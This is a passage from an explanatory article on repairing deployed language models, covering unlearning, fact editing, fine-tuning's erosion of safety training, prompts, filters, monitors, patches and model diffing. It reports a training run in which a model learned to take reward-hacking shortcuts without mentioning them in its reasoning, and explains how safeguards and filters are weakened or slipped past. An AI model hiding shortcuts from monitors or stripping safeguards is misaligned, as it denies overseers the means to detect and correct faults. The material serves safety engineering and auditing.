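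The other way was to block the answer near the end of the network, as gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to withstand later tampering, all did. The correct answer seemed to emerge about halfway through the layers and was suppressed just before the output. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most of these methods and several hundred for TAR.

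At least some of the remaining nine models probably still held the knowledge they seemed to have lost. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first only 32 to 47 per cent of the time. After the researchers intervened on the models' activations, the figure rose to between 72 and 84 per cent. Such an intervention can't add thousands of facts to a network, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

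A model can pass this test and still be less dangerous than it was before, because ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing it unprompted, and much easier than using it in an attack. The study also covers only one subject, but its criticism of the usual test applies more widely, because a model can do badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to what it knows. For example, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a model that knows the answers to multiple-choice questions but withholds them when the question seems harmful.

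Some newer methods target the hidden knowledge itself. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes the failure of earlier methods to "cover layers", which hide harmful knowledge stored elsewhere in the network. Its method estimates which blocks of layers hold the most unwanted knowledge, moves them from the unlearned model back into the original one, and trains them there. The original model has no cover layers, so training has to change the blocks themselves.

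Others doubt that removal after training is the right approach. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), someone determined to undo current unlearning can do so with a few steps of fine-tuning, and models aren't organised in a way that makes it easy to cut out an ability. The alternatives are to filter the knowledge out of the pre-training data or, as Anthropic has explored, to train it into a compartment that developers can remove.

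### Corrections that do not reach their consequences

Unlearning is meant to remove a fact from a model. Editing is harder, because replacing a fact should also change everything that follows from it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

When the insurer extended its deadline from 30 days to 60, the engineers edited that one fact. Suppose the assistant now says "60 days" whenever somebody asks for the deadline. On 10 April, a customer writes that she had an accident on 1 March and asks whether she can still claim. Forty days have passed, so the answer should be yes, but the assistant may still tell her that she is too late.

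The key-value picture of editing explains how this can happen. Suppose a memory with two weights outputs the deadline in days. The question "What is the deadline?" has the key (1, 0), and a question about a late claim has the key (0.2, 0.98). Before the edit, both keys give 30. The smallest change that makes the first key give 60 adds 30 to the first weight. This adds only 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the output for the second key, which becomes 36. The assistant would then treat a claim on day 40 as too late, even though it states the new deadline correctly.

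A real network doesn't store a deadline as a single number, and its problem may be worse. It may have learned from old conversations that claims made after six weeks are late, without working this out from the 30-day rule. If so, it would still treat those claims as late after the rule was corrected.

How far an edit spreads depends on how similar the activations are, which is a poor guide to whether one fact implies another. Two questions can have very different keys even when the answer to one implies the answer to the other, while unrelated facts about the same insurer may have similar keys. An edit can therefore fail to update answers that should change and also alter unrelated ones. The sequential edits to Qwen3 8B were consistent with this, since about half failed when the question was rephrased and few unrelated answers stayed the same. Rephrasing is the easiest test because it requires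 no reasoning, so there is little reason to expect edits to reach conclusions two or three steps away.

Deleting a fact can also affect related knowledge. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* cites findings that removing a fact affects knowledge from which it could be inferred, as well as knowledge shared by the deleted and retained data. This may be welcome when the fact is hazardous, but if the insurer deletes one customer's claim, the assistant could become worse at explaining the rule that decided the claim.

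### Safety training wears off

Safety training is a patch on a base model that would otherwise answer harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken it. The classic demonstration, from 2023, used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat, both long since superseded. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that a small amount of harmful training data was enough to override many of these models' safeguards. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also made the models comply with more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. A company could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to its own business.

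Harmless data like the insurer's 5,000 conversations can do this because nearly all of them contain a customer's question and a helpful answer. Each step of training makes helpful openings more probable, and hardly any examples contain a refusal that would preserve the old behaviour. Suppose the model originally begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 98 per cent of the time, or log-odds of 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 2, it still refuses 87 per cent of the time, but if fine-tuning lowers them by 4, it refuses only 47 per cent of the time. Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, there may be little to stop the model once it has begun to comply.

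Qi, Panda and colleagues, who measured that shallowness, also proposed two remedies. One trains the model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that its safety no longer depends on the opening. The other limits how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first few tokens. A different kind of defence is to place safety behaviour in neurons that ordinary tasks use little, so that later training mostly leaves them unchanged. One difficulty is that safety and helpfulness have been found to share many of their most important neurons.

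A simpler precaution is to mix examples of appropriate refusals into the new training data and repeat the safety tests after every modification. This can help a company that wants to keep its safeguards, but it does nothing to stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove them. Stanford HAI found in 2024 that no available defence could guarantee protection, either for open models or for those that customers could fine-tune only through the developer's service. Current unlearning methods go further than teaching a model to refuse, yet they fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, which suggests that open models still have no guaranteed defence.

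### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

A patch can also make a fault harder to see without making it rarer. One example comes from a recent Google experiment on a known weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that models sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model may write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Models that reason in writing before they answer often mention the shortcut in that reasoning, which gives developers a chance to notice it.

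Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

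To see why the penalty had this effect, suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, because it often fails, and a shortcut earns 1. If mentioning the shortcut carries a penalty of 0.8, taking it openly earns only 0.2, so the model learns not to. But taking it silently still earns 1, so RL will reinforce the silent shortcut over the honest attempt once the model happens to try it.

The fall of 61 per cent also overstates how much openness declined, or at least measures something different. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that number rose by 26 per cent in line with the signs in its solutions, the shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, a drop of only 10 per cent. Those it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. On these assumptions, much of the 61 per cent fall came from the model using fewer of the telltale words when it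 did discuss a shortcut. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the fault was getting worse.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The result calls for some caution because the run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

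### When suppression is good enough

One could reply that if a model never outputs a fact, it may not matter whether the weights still contain it, because users experience only what the model does. A filter that reliably blocks card numbers, for example, is useful although it removes nothing from the network. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects on behaviour, and treat both aims as legitimate.

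The reply is sound for some purposes. The insurer keeps its model's weights private, so outsiders cannot inspect the neurons or retrain the model. Shone and Dunlap's results don't show that a customer typing into a chat window could get at the hidden knowledge. For a company in this position, suppressing a fault works as well in practice as repairing it, provided that no prompt people actually send brings the fault back.

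That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Microsoft's researchers used questions and prompts, which any customer can also write. The insurer's own engineers will also keep changing the model, and even quantisation might undo the unlearning. If the 4-bit format can store 0.3 and 0.4 but nothing between them, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. The engineers who compressed the model would have no reason to think about the customer's records.

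Suppression is also insufficient when the promise was to delete data. If a customer asked the insurer to erase her data and the model's weights still contain it, the insurer has not fulfilled her request, even if the assistant never reveals the data. Suppression is even less adequate for models with open weights, because the developer cannot control what others do to them after release.

Google's penalty is a different kind of failure, because suppressing mentions of shortcuts more reliably would have made matters worse. The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, and the written reasoning was one of their ways of finding them. A penalty that eliminated every mention would have left the shortcuts in place and made them harder to find.

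## What do prompts, filters and monitors outside the network add?

Engineers can also use prompts, filters and monitors to suppress a fault without changing the weights. These are usually easier to test and withdraw than a modification, so engineers often try them first. But they leave the fault in the network, and they need maintenance of their own as they accumulate.

### One request, step by step

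On 10 April, a customer asks the travel insurer's assistant whether she can still claim for an accident on 1 March. An input filter searches her message for card numbers, finds none and passes the message on. The software then builds the model's input from the system prompt, any earlier conversation and her message, in that order. The system prompt now includes the 60-day deadline and the instruction never to promise a payout. The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights.

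The prompt only makes some answers more likely when the model writes a draft. An output filter then checks the draft, perhaps for wording that promises money, and either sends it or blocks it completely. A monitor receives a copy of the conversation and flags the conversation for staff if it looks odd, often after the customer has read the answer.

When a model can act as well as write, a monitor can check each action before it happens. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this for coding agents that ask to read, change or delete files. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle the requests they cover. A language model decides the rest, using the user's task, the proposed action and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the agent's internal reasoning. Other monitors read a model's reasoning, so they depend on it staying visible.

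### How add-ons compare with weight changes

| | Add-on | Modification of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read a prompt or a fixed rule, but not a learned filter | Engineers infer the effect from tests and activations |
| Versioning | A comparison of two prompts shows every changed line | A comparison shows changed numbers with no stated purpose |
| Rollback | Delete the line or switch off the filter | Restore earlier weights, often losing later improvements |
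| Reach | Only requests that pass through the add-on | Every copy of the modified model |
| Side effects | Possible, but they normally stop when the add-on goes | Possible, and later training may not remove them |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so outsiders can see how they change. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, turned this archive into a version history and compared the two releases. The newer prompt dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the new model did not overuse them. It also dropped a sentence naming the current US president, which the older model had needed because its training data ended too early. However, the archive leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

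Rollback can be quick too. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the day-long return to the previous weights.

A prompt's wide reach is useful, but it also spreads mistakes. Dingler's *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) recounts how one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations in May 2025. The company responded by publishing its prompts and requiring reviews of changes. A prompt's influence can also fade within a conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that stop following their initial instructions in long sessions, such as by no longer running tests after editing code. Its remedy is another add-on, which inserts short reminders just before points where the agent tends to go wrong.

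Changing a prompt can have side effects that are as hard to foresee as those of training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to its coding agent's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about quality, staff ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. In one test, the new line lowered performance by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

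Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It attributes the damage to the line in combination with other prompt changes, so entanglement can occur in text as well as in weights. But staff could delete one sentence and repeat the test, which is much less work than retraining a model without one of its reward signals. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt, and advises its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

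### The arithmetic of stacked filters

Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of harmful messages, and the insurer adds a second filter with the same miss rate. The share that passes both is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of the messages they should catch. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of those messages. If the second filter misses half of the messages that the first missed, the share that both miss rises to 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent.

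Adding a second filter also increases the number of harmless messages blocked. If each filter independently blocks 2 per cent of harmless messages, together they block about 4 per cent, because the chance of a harmless message passing both is 0.98 × 0.98. If half of the second filter's wrongful blocks fall on messages that the first already blocks, the total is 3 per cent. For 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the expected results are as follows.

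| Filters | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 198 |
| Two, independent errors | 1 | 392 |
| Two, half of the errors shared | 5 | 297 |

If the two filters' errors are independent, the second filter stops nine more harmful messages and blocks 194 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error costs the insurer.

Multiplying filters' miss rates assumes that they fail independently, which is a strong assumption, especially for filters built from similar language models. Mason (2026) warns in *Arbiter* that leading models may share blind spots from their training data, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. A fixed search for card numbers and a language model that judges meaning are more likely to make different mistakes, but their miss rates multiply only if both check the same messages.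 In AgentBouncer, the language model never reviews requests that the fixed rules have already settled, so it cannot catch the rules' mistakes.

A filter's miss rate also depends on the prompts it receives. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter with 12 billion weights, on three sets of harmful prompts. It missed 6.5 per cent of one set, 6.7 per cent of another and 53.6 per cent of the third. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing both filters, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

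### Prompt cascades and shifting foundations

A model that corrects another model's output can start a correction cascade, and instructions can accumulate in a prompt in a similar way. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) calls this a "prompt cascade". A team adds "be polite", then "do not promise refunds", then "respond in JSON" (a structured data format), until nobody can safely edit the prompt. The paper recommends checking some of these rules with ordinary code instead, or splitting the prompt into smaller ones with their own tests.

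Hydari and colleagues give an example of a system that is hard to change, an insurance workflow that one of them observed. Separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. Each agent added a delay and another place where the process could fail, and a change to one could require the team to recheck the whole chain. If each agent took four seconds, a customer would wait 12 seconds, but only about four if the agents ran at the same time. Hydari and colleagues suggest running agents in parallel like this when another prompt or wrapper would only add to the problem.

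They also describe debt that builds up even when the organisation changes nothing. A prompt that worked well may behave differently after the supplier updates the model, because "the foundation beneath the application shifted". To track the recurring costs, they propose adding up spending on tests, monitoring, retries, human help, rechecking, delays, computation and security, then dividing by the number of completed transactions. If the insurer spends £6,000 a month on these and completes 20,000 conversations, each conversation costs 30p. If a model update adds £2,000 of rechecking, the cost rises to 40p.

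The paper offers concepts and one author's observation of a workflow but no measurements, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues reviewed 60 earlier studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026). They identified 31 types of debt, linked them to 6 safety and 12 security concerns, and collected 34 guidelines for reducing the debt. The review summarizes what researchers have reported and doesn't measure how often each type causes harm. Their August paper, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), maps the 31 types onto agent systems. This mapping is also conceptual, but it suggests plausible faults to look for, such as inconsistent memories and errors that spread from one agent to the next.

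Mason analysed the published system prompts of three coding agents, which ranged from 245 to 1,490 lines. He divided the longest, from Claude Code, into 56 blocks and labelled 21 cases in which blocks interfered with one another. Four were direct contradictions. One part of the prompt required the agent always to use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for certain tasks prohibited its use. In 13 other cases, the prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words, so a later edit to one copy could create a new contradiction.

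Fifty-six blocks form 1,540 pairs, but simple checks for shared subjects left 100 to 200 worth comparing. Mason estimates that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without using a language model. Nobody independently repeated his labelling. He also examined only the text, and a contradiction there may do little harm if the model usually follows the sensible instruction.

Project instruction files, which developers use to tell coding agents how a project works, can go out of date in a similar way. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes files that an agent generated and nobody revised afterwards. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains why outdated instructions can cause damage even when the agent has read the current code. AI developers train models to prioritize instructions over text from tools, which protects them against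 hostile commands hidden in web pages. The agent also reads the project's code through a tool, so the same training makes it prioritize an outdated instruction over the code.

Technical debt in prompts can be relatively easy to remove. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules had prevented errors by weaker models but were wrong for certain requests. For example, Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments in code by default with one to match the surrounding code. According to Willison, the Claude Code team also found that long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse.

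The lack of measurable loss is encouraging but not conclusive, since the line about response length also passed Anthropic's tests at first. Thorough testing is expensive because the same prompt can produce different answers, so each test case has to be run several times. If a team has 500 test cases, samples five answers to each and uses three model calls per answer, checking one changed line takes 7,500 calls. Dingler argues that this recurring cost leads teams to test too little, whereas ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat.

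### Safety patches modelled on software updates

Software companies often fix faults between major releases with small patches. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for language models. Their patch consists of 50 virtual tokens placed before the user's input. Each virtual token is a list of numbers that training can set freely, so it need not correspond to a piece of text as an ordinary token does. For Llama 2 7B, the patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003 per cent as many as the model has.

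Training changes only these numbers, not the model's weights. First, the patched model learns to imitate responses from a safer reference model. Then direct preference optimisation teaches it to favour the reference model's responses over the original model's unsafe ones. The reference model only has to supply text, and it can belong to a different model family.

A patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 96 for the full safety-trained model. It occupies 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model, and slows responses by 2.5 per cent. The toxicity test sampled 25 responses to each of a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. With the patch, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic response fell from 99.2 to 12.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B, and from 98.3 to 45.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model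 predicts the text, rose from 8.67 to 10.85 for Llama 2 and from 8.04 to 14.40 for Llama 3, which suggests some loss of fluency.

On a separate test of harmful requests, patches reduced the rate of unsafe responses in three models from 68–70 per cent to zero. That result alone does not show whether the patched models refuse only harmful requests or nearly all requests.

The comparison with software is weakest when a model needs two patches. Arif and colleagues trained one patch to reduce toxic language and another to reduce gender bias, then tried several ways to combine them in Llama 2 7B. The bias score below is the share of responses with gendered words such as "he" or "she", so lower is better.

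| Patch or combination | Prompts with a toxic response | Responses with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
| Second patch trained on top of the first | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained for both in turn | 58% | 3% |

The last two rows come from mixing examples of the first problem into training on the second. Averaging the patches removed all of the first patch's benefit on toxicity, and stacking them removed most of it. The bias patch alone produced no toxic responses, but its text was so degraded that this means little. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that simply joining patches can handle several risks. The paper's best combination required further training of the first patch, so the two fixes were no longer separate.

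These patches are modular in that an engineer can attach or remove one without changing the model. However, adding one can undo another, which is a problem for a long series of fixes. People also cannot read them as they would a written prompt. Dingler describes learned prompt vectors as "uninterpretable tensors", meaning arrays of numbers.

### A correction generated for each fine-tuned model

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Aliev and colleagues developed HyperSafe to address this without changing the fine-tuned model. HyperSafe adds a small side network that reads the model's activations and scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). It refuses prompts that score at least 0.5 and passes the rest to the model as usual.

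Each fine-tuned model needs its own side network. To avoid training a new one each time, the team trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The software runs the model on 50 prompts from its new task and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork uses these averages to generate the side network in less than a minute on one GPU. The side network is 3 to 4 per cent as large as the model.

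The researchers tested the method on 12 fine-tuning tasks that the hypernetwork had not been trained on, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful responses to between 19 and 31 per cent, depending on the model and test. HyperSafe brought it below 1 per cent in every case. Average accuracy fell by less than one point, although Llama's accuracy on two tasks fell by about 3.5 points.

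The team also repaired the models by fine-tuning their weights on a single safety example. This reduced harmful responses too, but lowered Llama's average accuracy from 69.3 to 54.0 per cent. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 18.8 per cent. This is good evidence that an add-on can have milder side effects than a weight change aimed at the same fault, at least when the weight change is fine-tuning on a single example.

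If the insurer fine-tunes the same base model again, its engineers need to collect new activations and generate another side network, but if they move to a different base model, they need a new hypernetwork. In the experiments, training a hypernetwork required 18 fine-tuned models, each with a separately trained side network. When the team left the instruction-following tasks out of this set, the harmful rate rose from 0.05 to 4.88 per cent.

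HyperSafe therefore reduces the work needed after each round of fine-tuning, but much of the work must be done when the base model changes. Its tests covered fine-tuning but not the sequence of editing, unlearning and quantisation used in the insurer's assistant. Those changes could alter the activations in ways that the hypernetwork's training did not cover, so the engineers would have to repeat the safety tests even if generating the side network took only a minute.

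### When an add-on is the right repair

The insurer's claims deadline arguably should never have been put in the weights. A line in the system prompt is easy to update when the rule changes and, unlike an edit to the old weights, can be reused with the next model. Ordinary code would be more reliable still. It could calculate that 40 days have passed since the accident, compare this with the 60-day limit and give the result to the assistant. An output filter similarly suits a firm rule such as never revealing a full card number.

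However, a filter does not delete the former customer's records from the model. If the insurer later shares the model with a partner that doesn't use the filter, the partner's customers could receive her claim number.

Postponing a repair and using a temporary prompt instruction can still be sensible, as it was when OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins. The instruction becomes technical debt if it stays after the model no longer needs it. The insurer's engineers can limit that debt by recording which fault each instruction addresses and testing the system without the instruction whenever they change the model.

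## Can researchers read from a network what a modification did?

Researchers can often tell from a model's activations what a narrow modification taught it. They do much worse when the training data was varied, as it usually is in commercial post-training. Engineers can learn little from a list of changed weights, so in model diffing, researchers compare the internals of two versions of a model and try to describe the change in terms people can understand.

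### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text. If h_base is the list of activations at some layer and token in the original model, and h_ft is the same list in the fine-tuned model, the difference is

δ = h_ft − h_base.

The difference in activations on a single text depends partly on that text. Averaging the differences over many texts cancels much of this variation and leaves what fine-tuning adds on every text. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the differences on three unrelated texts are (1.1, −0.3), (0.9, 0.4) and (1.0, −0.1). The average is (1, 0), so fine-tuning adds about 1 to the first activation whatever the text is about.

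In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 web text samples unrelated to the fine-tuning. They interpreted this average difference in three ways. They fed it into the network's last step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, and listed the most probable tokens. They also inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and recorded the output. Finally, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. Fine-tuning only on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Its average difference produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers added it while the model wrote a joke about a barista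 and a physicist, the joke included a cat.

The researchers gave these clues to an agent running on GPT-5, so that the result would not depend on their own interpretation. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model before describing what the fine-tuning was for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The 33 test models came from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats.

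| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 (usually the broad subject) | Grade of at least 4 (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39 per cent | 1 per cent |

The differences were clearly more useful than a long conversation with the model. But the method identified the subject of the training far more often than the details, which engineers usually need to make a repair. For example, an engineer who learns that a model was trained on cake recipes still has to find out which oven temperature is wrong.

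### One dictionary for two models

An average over random text can reveal only what fine-tuning adds on all inputs. To find a change that appears on particular inputs, researchers can train a crosscoder, which describes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models with a single dictionary of features.

Let x_base and x_ft be the two models' activations on the same token. The crosscoder multiplies each by a learned matrix, averages the two results and keeps only the largest entries. This gives z, a list of feature strengths that are mostly zero. Two more learned matrices, W_base and W_ft, turn z back into activations. Training chooses all four matrices to minimise

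‖x_base − W_base z‖² + ‖x_ft − W_ft z‖²,

added up over many tokens. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each term is a squared reconstruction error.

Column i of W_base, written dᵢ_base, is the direction that feature i adds in the original model, and dᵢ_ft is its direction in the fine-tuned model. Researchers compare their lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ_ft‖ / (‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_ft‖).

If the feature's vector has length 1 in both models, Rᵢ is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the length is 0.1 in the original model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model, Rᵢ is 0.95, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced the feature or made it much stronger. A value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

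### False differences and missed ones

The ratio can mislead, depending on how training keeps z sparse. Early crosscoders used a penalty proportional to each feature's strength times its two lengths. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that this kind of penalty causes shrinkage and latent decoupling, both of which can make an old concept look new.

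The penalty makes the learned lengths too short, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a concept has length 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one, and training minimises (true length − learned length)² + 0.4 × learned length for each model. The learned lengths are then 0 and 0.8, so R is 1, the same value it would have if the original model lacked the concept.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept as two features, one for each model. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared feature of strength 1 adds 1 + 1 to the penalty. Two separate features add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Newer crosscoders mostly avoid this by limiting the number of active features, because two separate features use up twice as much of that limit as a shared one.

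That limit also has a drawback, because it favours features that remove more error over those that capture small changes. Suppose a shared feature is active on one token in ten and removes 4 units of squared error each time, while a feature from fine-tuning is active on one token in a thousand and removes 0.25. On average, the shared feature removes 0.4 units per token and the new one 0.00025, a 1,600-fold difference. The crosscoder may leave out the new feature even if it controls the behaviour the engineers are looking for.

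Kassem and colleagues changed the objective to correct for this. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and adds the term

‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²,

where z_Δ is z with the shared features set to zero. The unshared features must therefore account for the difference between the models. The team also had each model write answers to the same prompts and ran both models on both sets of answers, since the answers differ most where fine-tuning changed something.

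They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights and examined only the three features with the most extreme ratios in each. In one model with false beliefs about an abortion vote, a top feature responded to words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". Adding or subtracting such features changed the corresponding behaviour. The method did better than earlier approaches based on sparse dictionaries and about as well as subtracting average activations, and it didn't need an agent to ask questions. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, but the team found that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

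Researchers cannot simply subtract one model's activations from another's when the architectures differ, because the activations may not have the same number of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model that play no part in reconstructing the other. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two chat models from different companies. One feature found only in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one found only in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found a single version of the Qwen feature that was less exclusive to Qwen, and missed the Llama feature.

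Reserving features for one model also produces false alarms. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design generally found more of the real differences but labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they think missing a difference is worse for an auditor than checking a false alarm. That seems right for a safety audit before a release, but less so for a small team that has to investigate every flagged feature.

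### Traces that fade in mixed training

Most of these tests used models that researchers had deliberately given one odd behaviour. Such models are convenient because the right answer is known, but they may be unusually easy to read.

Minder and colleagues explain why. If every training document is about cakes, the network can lower its loss by adding a constant "cake" signal to its activations, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary web text it fell in two of them, as one would expect if the signal was a form of overfitting. (The third result was hard to interpret because the intervention disrupted that model in general.)

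The trace weakened when the team added unrelated pre-training text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 unrelated samples reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. The decline was partly because the models learned the false facts less well, though this effect was much smaller in models other than Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

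This is a serious limitation for maintenance. The post-training data for a model like Olmo 3 combines mathematics, code, chat and instructions, so it has no single subject. A fault could come from a small part of that data and leave no constant signal to find.

A stricter comparison has to rule out that a model is hard to read only because it learned the behaviour less well. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion weights each to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 with some of the data altered to suit the quirk, which is closer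 to how a fault would arise in a real product.

They then tried to recover each quirk with four tools, including steering and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Success varied greatly with the training method, even among models that showed the quirk equally often. Quirks from the altered preference training were often among the hardest to find, but no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and model family.

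The researchers also trained ordinary models to imitate answers from the first set of models, and so learn their quirks. These 96 copies were generally much harder to read than the models they imitated. Many developers now inherit models trained on another model's outputs, so they could have a poor chance of reading a fault passed on this way from the activations. The experiments used very small models, so the size of the effect in large ones is uncertain.

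Researchers can sometimes read the effects of broad training from a network. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to follow how behaviour related to recognising tests emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also suggest that diffing could have flagged the sycophancy of GPT-4o's April 2025 update before its release. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and the update came from the kind of mixed training that leaves the faintest traces.

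### What auditors gain from looking inside

Neuron readings raised the share of correct audits from 61 to 75 per cent in Anthropic's neuron study, but researchers had built the faulty models for the study, and a fault from a long production run might be harder to find. Neurons can also be read without first training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

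Another approach translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. RL rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a test where auditing agents had to fully investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The method needs only the modified model, so it could help engineers who no longer have the earlier version. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so auditors need to check them by other means.

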